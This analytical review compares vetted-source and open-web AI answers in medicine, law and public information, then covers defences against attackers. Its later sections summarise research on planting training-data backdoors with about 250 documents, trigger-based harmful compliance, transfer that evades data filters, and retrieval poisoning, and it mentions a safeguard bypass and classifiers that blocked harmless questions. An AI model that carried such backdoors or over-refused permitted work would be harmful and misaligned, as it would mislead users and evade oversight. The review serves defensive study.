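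The same post describes the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement. But the 0.38% came from a different model, a different set of rules and a sample of whole conversations. The rebuilt older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and two of the intermediate designs refused fewer than the final system. The demonstrated gains are mostly in cost and resistance to attack, and the gain in refusals is much smaller.

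The 0.05% also counts every refused query, whether the refusal was right or wrong, so the rate of wrong refusals can't be higher than that. At that rate, the system refuses 500 queries per million. If ten of those million were dangerous and the system caught them all, only 2% of its refusals would be correct. A developer may reasonably accept that for weapons.

### Checks that find errors later

An auditor who reads old answers cannot stop them, but can find out how often the system fails. If a share *p* of answers is wrong and the auditor reads *n* at random, the chance of seeing at least one wrong answer is

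1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one answer in a hundred is wrong, an auditor who reads 300 random answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At one error in ten thousand, the chance falls to about 3%, even if the auditor recognises every error. Random samples are therefore good for estimating common failures but poor at finding rare ones. To find those, an auditor has to read extra answers on risky subjects, such as drug combinations.

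Patil and colleagues recommend audit logs and regular sampling even for software that only drafts clinical notes. But keeping logs reduces privacy, and Ansari notes that monitoring each query intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run.

The same software can block an answer or only detect it later, depending on whether the chatbot waits for the check before replying. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner should examine. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check without making the chatbot wait for the result. This avoids a delay, but the user may have read the answer before the check finishes.

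User reports are better at revealing wrong refusals than wrong answers. Someone who asks a harmless question and gets a refusal knows something has gone wrong, while someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* invites users to report mistaken blocks and says the reports help the company narrow its checks. Users can report a block only if they can see it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had made its safeguards on the development of advanced AI models visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

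Corrections can be quick if they are narrow. In January 2026, after the *Guardian* found misleading health information in Google's AI-written search summaries, Google removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range of liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded questions could still produce a summary.

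Broader corrections take weeks. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of the model's release, and it blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Fable 5's biology check needed the opposite correction, because Anthropic had released the model with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model, although the question got a normal answer within days. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier.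 In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Expecting to fix a trained classifier "the day a new failure appears" is therefore optimistic, though a few weeks is still fast compared with building a new model.

### Where a check gets its standard

Someone has to choose what to check an answer against, and critics of output oversight can fairly call this choice a kind of curation.

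| Check | What it compares the answer with | Who chooses that standard |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness check | The cited documents | Whoever approves the document collection |
| Database comparison | Recorded facts | The database's editors |
| Classifier | Patterns learned from rules and labelled examples | The developer and its advisers |
| Human review | The reviewer's knowledge and reference books | Teachers, publishers and the reviewer |
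| Later audit | A marking guide, often with reference books | Whoever commissions the audit |

The proof by Kalai and colleagues supports the critics, although it began as an argument for checking. It shows that writing true statements is in a sense harder than recognising them, but not that recognising them is easy. If a birthday is missing from the training data, a second model trained on the same data also needs an outside source, such as a register of births, to tell the right date from a wrong one.

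The same problem arises when a developer wants to keep material out of a system altogether. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman. The filter must recognise Spiderman, and its developers will probably have trained it on pictures of him. They can remove the character from the image generator, but the complete system still depends on a collection of Spiderman pictures.

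Anthropic's classifiers similarly depend on curation. When the company rewrote Fable 5's biology rules, it was deciding which examples the classifier, rather than the chatbot, should learn from. The checks on Fable models also cover the search results and files that the model reads, so a document can trigger a block before Claude has written anything.

Software can catch some errors without a curated reference. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. A one-line program would give the correct answer, which is one. Software can also check arithmetic, run code or detect contradictions within an answer. It can't check most medical and legal answers this way, because they depend on facts about the world.

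Supporters of output oversight can accept the objection and still defend the practice. A hospital can maintain a list of dangerous drug pairs far more easily than it can vet everything a model has learned, and it can apply that list to any chatbot it buys. The list is most useful if it draws on different sources from the chatbot's. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier made less correlated mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. However, the probe and the classifier had both learned from data built on the same constitution, so a mistake in its rules could affect both. Likewise, if a hospital's list and its chatbot's library copy the same outdated manual, the manual's errors will pass the check.

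## Whether vetted sources give better answers

Supporters of curation assume that a model answers better when it reads only approved sources. Researchers can test this by asking the same model the same questions with and without those sources, but the result depends heavily on what the model gets instead. Testing whether vetting helps requires a comparison with open web search, because a comparison with the model's unaided memory shows only whether having the documents helps.

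### Neurology questions with and without an allowlist

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) compared open web search with search restricted to two domains, aan.com and neurology.org. These sites carry the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines and journal articles. The study used 130 questions based on the guidelines. Half were factual, and half described a patient and asked what to do.

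The researchers put each question to three versions of the AI search product Perplexity, four times with the allowlist and four times without it. They also put each question four times to OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches its own index of biomedical literature. This produced 3,640 answers. Two neurologists scored every answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled their disagreements. They rated an answer "correct" if its recommendation was right, "inaccurate" if it was partly incomplete or had a small error that could mislead, and "wrong" if it was incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful.

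| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, allowlist | Reduction in answers rated inaccurate or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% | 45% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% | 39% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% | 42% |

The allowlist raised the share of correct answers by 18 percentage points in the weakest version and by 8 in the other two. The stronger versions gained less partly because they had fewer faulty answers to fix. The allowlist removed a similar proportion of the faulty answers in all three versions, as the last column shows. The team estimates that it also halved the variation in ratings when they repeated a question.

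In the stronger versions, however, the allowlist mostly removed milder faults. Sonar gave wrong answers about 12% of the time on the open web, and the allowlist cut that rate by a third. In Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, almost all of the improvement came from turning incomplete or slightly misleading answers into correct ones. That is useful, but wrong answers, which are the most likely to hurt a patient, were almost as common as before.

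The test also favoured the allowlist, because the questions came from guidelines published on the two permitted sites. The allowlist therefore directed the search to the answers as well as keeping out bad pages. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that they had partly paraphrased the guidelines and that no system came close to a perfect score. They also argue that OpenEvidence did about as well without being restricted to those two sites, which would suggest that authoritative sources in general were responsible.

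That last argument is weak. OpenEvidence got 82.5% right, which is closer to the two stronger Perplexity versions' scores on the open web than to their scores with the allowlist. This result is equally consistent with the allowlist having helped mainly by matching the questions. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the company does not disclose which model OpenEvidence uses.

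### An Icelandic archive against the open web

Neurologists have good guidelines on a few well-known sites. A public information service has a harder job because people may ask it about anything in the news. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines one such service, Evrópuvefur, before its relaunch. The University of Iceland runs the site with government funding to answer questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining.

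The service has an archive of articles that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. The team asked Google's Gemini models 287 questions twice, once with about 670 of these articles as the source and once with open web search. A language model, not real users, wrote the questions from material in the public debate, and they tested reasoning more than trivia.

Five social science students, chosen for their knowledge of European affairs and paid per answer, reviewed 449 of the 574 answers. They judged each against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it answered the question and whether it was factually accurate. They separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

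The web answers did far better on coverage. Reviewers judged that they answered the question 91.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the archive answers. Reviewers saw both versions for 179 questions. Of these, the web version alone answered 82 and the archive version alone answered eight.

In 87% of the reviews that failed the archive version on this criterion, the answer said that Evrópuvefur's material did not contain enough information. Einarsson and colleagues consider this close to what a public service should do when its sources fall short. The gap also reflects neglect as much as curation, because nobody had updated the archive since 2013. The archive version did worst on questions about positions in the current debate, leaving 59% unanswered. Coverage also seems to have mattered for the World Bank's AVA, which refused fewer questions once its library grew.

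Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%), compared with 16 of the 262 archive answers (6%). These figures are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag an archive article only as outdated, since editors had already approved it. The study therefore didn't test its assumption that the archive was trustworthy.

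Reviewers flagged about one in ten of the 1,088 sources cited in the 187 answers. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports where the answer could have cited the original.

Better sources did not clearly make the answers more accurate. The web version scored higher on accuracy overall, but a refusal tends to fail several criteria at once, so the team recalculated the scores using only the reviews in which the answer addressed the question.

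| Share of reviews that passed the answer | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered only | Web, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71% | 81% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85% | 79% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% | 87% | 72% |

The difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant once the unanswered questions were removed. The archive answers scored higher on language and readiness for publication. This comparison may still favor the archive version, because it answered only the questions that its articles covered, and those may have been easier.

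A user would have had trouble telling which web answers had poor sources. Reviewers said that 73% of the web answers with a flagged source read well, compared with 83% of the others, and that 90% and 93% respectively answered the question. Neither difference was statistically significant, although both favoured the unflagged answers and a larger study might have confirmed a small gap. The reviewers' overall editorial judgments differed more. They considered only 47% of the flagged answers publishable, compared with 81% of the rest. Asking editors whether they would publish an answer may therefore catch some poor sourcing that a check on fluency and relevance would miss.

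The web version cited these sources despite instructions to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, and to prefer a list of trusted domains. To measure the effect of the list, the team ran all 287 questions twice more, once with the list in the prompt and once without it. Including the list raised the share of citations going to those domains only from 12% to 21%. The test measured how closely the model followed the list, not the quality of its sources, since pages outside the list are not necessarily bad. But the result supports the advice to set an allowlist in the search tool rather than in the prompt.

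The choice of sources was also unstable. The version under review did not cite RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of its 287 web answers. In the prompt test, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. The model and questions were the same and the prompt was nearly identical, but the software collected the citations in a different format and the runs were a few days apart. An institution that audits its chatbot's sources would have to repeat the audit after even a small technical change.

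The study's main weakness is that only 82 of the 449 answers (18%) had more than one reviewer. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six answers. When reviewers rated the same answer, they agreed fairly well on whether its scope was appropriate but poorly on whether it was publishable. Reviewers could also see whether an answer came from the archive or the web. The 35% is therefore the share of web answers in which at least one reviewer objected to a source, and another panel might have produced a noticeably different figure.

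Einarsson and colleagues call the result a trade-off between coverage and trust. An institution can reduce this trade-off by combining the two approaches. The team had left Evrópuvefur's own site off the list of trusted domains to measure the quality of other sources. Reviewers noticed several web answers that cited a weaker source than an article already in the archive. The team suggests adding the archive to the web version's sources, which would take little work.

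### Closed legal databases

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy AI systems built on vetted collections. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the US legal research market, and in 2023 and 2024 both added chatbots to their databases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) with just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

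The three products they tested hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did from memory but far more often than the companies had advertised. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or refusals to more than 60% of the questions because it drew on a narrower library of guidance that the company's own lawyers had written and edited.

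Many of the bad answers cited real documents. In a preliminary trial, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a link to a real case that had not been overturned, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer must open and understand the source to notice them.

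Vetting sources offers limited protection against wrong answers about the law. A library of court decisions has to include overruled ones, because lawyers need them to follow how the law developed. Approval shows that a decision is authentic, but not that it still applies or that it binds the court in question.

The products have changed since then, and beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the 2024 results to current versions. The same post reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed. These reports show that the problem persists, but they don't measure how common it is.

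Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) used 200 questions to compare three specialised legal products, which drew on closed legal databases, with ChatGPT, which searched the open web. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. The legal products scored six points higher on the quality of the authorities they cited, except on questions that needed the latest material, where ChatGPT did better.

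These results follow much the same pattern as in Iceland, with similar accuracy, better sources and weaker coverage of recent events. The comparison is only suggestive, because the products differed in their models as well as their sources. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that none of the market leaders took part. Vals AI also lets companies withdraw their products before publication.

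Other tests gave different systems the same law to work from, and the results still varied widely. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. Westlaw's AI survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while the best ordinary RAG system from earlier work got 66%. Westlaw's tool answered yes too often, with 91% recall but only 50% precision. Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant laws, with only 29% recall.

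STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, got 83% right. It splits each legal code by its headings and adds the relevant definitions and cross-references to each piece. All three tools were meant to search state statutes, so the gap probably has more to do with how the software processed the law than with the quality of the sources. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Westlaw, whose tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut the background information.

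The answer key was also a vetted source, and checking STARA's outputs exposed gaps in it. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile the key each year. When the team investigated STARA's apparent mistakes, it found that many were omissions by the lawyers. For example, they had missed self-employment programmes or the laws authorising them in five states. After the team corrected such cases, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. The team did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so this figure should not be compared with their scores.

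*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested systems whose sources were even more tightly restricted, to either the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, or a national civil code. Across combinations of two search methods and four models, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support. The search method made a large difference. When GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR, 20% of its answers had an unsupported claim with keyword search and 36% with embedding search. GPT-5's answers were long, and only 1.5% of its individual claims about the GDPR were unsupported with keyword search, but the 20% figure matters more to a reader who needs the whole answer to be right.

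*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models both open web search and a database of US court decisions. Practising lawyers wrote the 413 questions. An answer passed only if it contained every required element and its citations checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them.

The standard was strict, and the same model earned 85% when partial credit counted, so the pass rate is not comparable with the error rates from 2024. The reasons questions were hard are more relevant to curation. On average, models passed 20% of the questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, compared with 30% of the others. Those authorities were mostly legitimate, so an allowlist would not have helped much.

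A closed collection also depends on the model indicating when the right document is missing. Gemini usually did so with the Icelandic archive, but this may not hold elsewhere. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models extracts from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged with the cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

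Demir mostly tested inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better. Jev, a specialised model that gives probabilities instead of text, was the most cautious and picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items, but it also declined to answer 26% of the items that did have a right answer. The mistake is common in real courts. A public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

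### Clinical guidelines against a model's memory

Some of the largest reported gains come from medicine, where researchers have often compared retrieval with no retrieval. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answers with a key taken from the guideline. With the passages, the share of answers with false or invented content fell from 42% to 4%, and for GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the test, from 28% to 4%.

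Overall accuracy improved less evenly, by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The gain was large in the three weaker models but not statistically significant in DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5, which had less room to improve. When the team tried 25 more questions from the same guideline, all five models improved significantly, including GPT-5 by 0.64 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 1.24. Whether the guideline helped a strong model therefore depended on which questions the team asked.

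As in the neurology trial, the answer key came from the same source the model was permitted to use, so an answer that followed another country's sound advice might have been marked wrong. The comparison was with answers from the model's memory, so the result doesn't show that a vetted guideline gives better answers than a web search, which might have found the same guideline.

The 42% figure is also open to doubt. The team relied on an automated judge because, 98.5% of the time, its human experts could tell which answers had used the guideline, even after software had removed the citations. In an earlier round, three specialists had found false or invented content in only 1% to 11% of answers. The chatbot with the guideline had a rate of 7%, higher than three of the four models without access to outside documents. Vollmer and colleagues say the two rounds are not directly comparable and prefer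 the later one, which held each model fixed. That preference is reasonable, but a difference this large suggests that the result depends a good deal on the judge and on what counts as an error.

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the benchmark, but its evidence can't show whether retrieval improves accuracy. It concludes that retrieval "improved usability without improving accuracy", yet only one of the 11 studies it reviews tested retrieval. In that study, 20 caregivers filled in a usability questionnaire, on which the system with retrieval scored 83.8 and ordinary ChatGPT 72.5. A usability questionnaire doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate.

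More useful evidence comes from a meta-analysis that Vollmer and colleagues cite, which pooled biomedical studies and found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). If a model got 60% of questions right without retrieval, an odds ratio of 1.35 would raise that to about 67%. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than a fall from 42% to 4% might suggest.

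### Whether better models need source control less

Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the gain in accuracy from a vetted library of medical guidelines may shrink as models improve or absorb the guidelines in training. They expect the lasting benefit to be auditability, meaning that a doctor can trace each recommendation to the exact passage and version of the guideline.

The neurology trial offers some evidence that stronger models are less affected by poor sources. When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a news site or a blog, the odds of a higher rating halved. For the stronger model, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, Masanneck and colleagues found no significant link between the type of source and the quality of the answer.

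However, other results suggest that even stronger models do not judge sources well on their own. The allowlist removed about two-fifths of the faulty answers in both of the stronger Perplexity versions. In Iceland, a much newer model cited partisan and opinion pages despite instructions to avoid them.

A strong model may do well on the open web because it identifies bad pages and ignores them, or because it learned the answer in training and gives it regardless of what is on the page. Established neurology guidelines could easily have been in the training data, but the latest arguments in an Icelandic referendum could not. This difference may explain why the strongest model in the neurology trial seemed not to depend on its sources while Gemini relied on weak ones, but none of the studies was designed to separate the two explanations.

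A suitable test would ask several generations of models the same questions under four conditions: no documents, open web search, an allowlist that matches the questions, and an allowlist of equally respected sites that doesn't. Masanneck and colleagues propose a version of the last condition, in which a model would answer questions based on American guidelines using only European ones. If the mismatched list worked nearly as well as the matching one, the benefit would come from keeping out bad pages rather than from pointing the model to the right one.

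Some questions should be about facts that changed after the newest model's training ended, so that no model could answer them from its training data. Others should have no answer in the permitted sources, to show which models respond that they found none. At least two people should grade every answer without knowing which condition produced it, and they should count harmful errors separately from minor ones.

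If models are getting better at judging sources, the gap between open web search and the allowlists should narrow with each generation, even for recent facts. If it narrows only for older facts, newer models have only learned more facts, and they will still need someone to choose their sources when the facts have changed since their training.

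## Whether curators can keep planted material out

None of the tests described so far included an attacker. Some of the sources were outdated or partisan, but the researchers had not planted anything in them. An attacker who wants to change a chatbot's answers can study the curators' rules, adapt to them and try again. Curators may face attackers in both the training corpus and the documents that a system retrieves, and the training corpus is much harder to defend.

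### How few documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks on training data as a percentage of the corpus. One earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%. Large models look fairly safe on that assumption, because 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could insert.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of planted documents in a corpus hardly matters. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, placed at random.

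The planted documents were meant to create a simple backdoor, so that the model would write normally until it encountered a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

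The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 planted documents were enough. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to plant about 600 times as much. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

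The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the much smaller round of training that developers usually run after the initial one to turn the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. With between 50 and 90 planted examples, the switch worked more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another test, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference.

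Ordinary testing would probably miss such a backdoor. The team put a language-switching backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The altered model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The initial-training experiments tested only simple backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish or switch languages. A backdoor that gave false advice about one drug to one kind of patient might need many more documents, and Souly and colleagues leave that question open. The largest model tested was also small compared with current commercial systems.

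Later training can weaken a backdoor too. When the team continued to train the Pythia model on clean text, the language switch slowly became less reliable. They then imitated the safety training that developers give their models, using examples of German questions with English answers. This cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the team knew which behaviour to remove, and a developer unaware of a backdoor would not. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that some backdoors survive safety training, especially in larger models, although they had inserted those backdoors after the initial training. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from planted web pages to a finished product that misbehaves.

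### Searching for 250 documents

Suppose that a curator wants to find the planted documents by reading. The largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens. If an average document is 1,000 tokens long (an assumption), that makes 260 million documents, of which 250 are planted. The formula for an auditor who samples a chatbot's answers works here as well. A curator who reads *n* random documents meets at least one planted one with probability

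1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ

A curator who reads 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of coming across a planted one. For a 95% chance, the curator would have to read about 3.1 million, which would take one person 78 years of full-time work at three minutes per document. The curator would also have to recognise the planted document on sight, which would be easy if it were gibberish and perhaps impossible if it were subtler.

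Software can read everything, so a filter looks more promising. If it catches a share *r* of the planted documents, an attacker who plants *N* of them gets *N*(1 − *r*) through. To get 250 through, the attacker needs

*N* = 250 / (1 − *r*)

An attacker who needs 250 documents to get past the filter must publish 2,500 if it catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. The filter would have to catch 99.9% to raise the number to 250,000, roughly the 0.1% of the corpus that the earlier experiment assumed. Filters are still worth having, because publishing 25,000 pages instead of 250 takes more websites or accounts and is more likely to attract attention.

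False alarms matter less when filtering documents than when checking answers. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents, it would flag 2.6 million of them to catch at most 250 planted ones, a precision below 0.01%. That is too many to review by hand, but a developer can delete everything the filter flags, and losing 1% of a corpus does little harm unless the deleted pages have something valuable in common.

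The formula also treats *r* as a fixed property of the filter, which favors the curator. The documents behind one backdoor probably resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker with access to the same filter could also test in advance whether it would catch them.

In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider it "impractical and prohibitively expensive" for experts to screen the training data of medical models, even though Alber and colleagues found that misinformation in 0.001% of training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. Goh and colleagues would instead have developers document their data sources, selection methods and filters, and have a hospital's security staff verify this record before the model is used. They compare this to the rules that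 make drug manufacturers disclose the origin of their ingredients.

They also advise developers to prefer collections with more human moderation. This helps, but attackers can still get material into moderated sites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training corpus. If 250 documents are enough for an attack, an attacker would need only a tiny fraction of those tokens.

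### Filtering out a whole topic

Filtering training data works much better when curators know what they are looking for. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep open-weight models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They could not safely test for the dangerous knowledge itself, so they tested models with less harmful questions on related subjects, such as virology and genetic engineering.

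Their filter has two stages. In the first, software searches each document for terms from a blocklist that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the corpus. In the second, a small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents estimates whether each flagged document contains the unwanted material, so that harmless biology can still be included. Because the second stage processes only flagged documents, the whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

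The team also tried skipping the second stage and deleting everything the blocklist flagged. This "strong filter" removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a short final phase that used higher-quality text. A weaker version used the same filter in the main phase but both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on either filtered or unfiltered text, keeping the total amount the same. They had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. The team found no loss of general ability on tests of common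 sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models still resisted learning it after the team retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. It wore off quickly even when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

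It is less clear how much protection 10,000 steps gives. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to do 100 steps could probably do thousands. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering the training data did not stop models from using the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a research abstract containing the answer to each of 1,000 questions, and the filtered models used the abstracts well. They suggest this could be useful for models that run only on their developer's computers, because the developer could leave sensitive biology out of the training corpus and let trusted researchers' chatbots retrieve it from a separate database.

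Circuit breaking, by contrast, stopped models from using the abstracts but was easy to undo by retraining. Models with both defences held up better across the range of attacks than models with either alone, but none of them withstood retraining followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

The team also planted false biology in the training corpus, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain than filtering alone did. This failed, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because they exposed the models to the vocabulary of the questions.

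### Why a topic is easier to remove than a disguised document

The biology filter had advantages that a filter for planted documents would lack. A paper that teaches virology has to use virology terms, and its authors have no reason to hide the subject. A planted document can be about anything, and the curator does not know the trigger or what the backdoor will do, so the curator has no obvious list of words to start from.

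The biology filter could also make mistakes in both directions without much harm. O'Brien and colleagues deleted about one document in twelve to be safe, and saw no loss in general ability. If they missed a few papers, the model might pick up a few facts. A filter for planted documents has much less room for error, because 250 missed documents out of 260 million could be the entire attack.

Some unwanted behaviour has no clear topic either. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which removing toxic or harmful text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate than models trained on everything. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Their hypothesis fits both sets of results. A backdoor is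 awkward for curators because, like a precise fact, it can come from a handful of documents, but those documents need not share a subject.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Research on subliminal learning suggests that curators may miss planted material even if they read every item. In these experiments, a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then writes lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any list that contains anything else, so a curator who inspected the remaining lists would see only numbers. A second model, the "student", trains on these lists and becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

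*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. The team trained students on 10,000 lists each, mostly using Alibaba's model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The effect depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. It was strongest when that set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the team trained all of the model's parameters. Preferences for some animals, such as the dolphin, never transferred, and Llama 3.1, one of the models tested, showed no effect.

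Most of the effect also depended on giving the student the same standing instructions in the test as in training. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, this rose to as much as 50.4% with the training instructions, but only to about 13% without them. A developer who changed the instructions before release might remove most of the effect by accident.

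That is reassuring about the original form of subliminal learning, at least in small open models, but it may not hold for deliberate attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified version of the technique that worked whichever model produced the data and whichever model trained on it. It survived 11 defences that act on the data, including having another model paraphrase every item.

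If filtering and paraphrasing both fail, a curator can still reject the whole dataset because of who made it, provided there is a reliable record of where the data came from. This is practical for fine-tuning data, which developers often buy or generate with another model, but much less so for a corpus gathered from millions of websites. Draganov and colleagues also recommend examining the model's internal workings and auditing it after training, neither of which is part of curating data.

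### Planted comments in AI search

An attack on retrieval needs far less text and no training run. *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper, showed that a small number of malicious texts in a retrieval collection could make a RAG system give the attacker's chosen answer to particular questions. But the attacker in the experiment could already add documents to the collection, which is often unrealistic for a private or vetted one.

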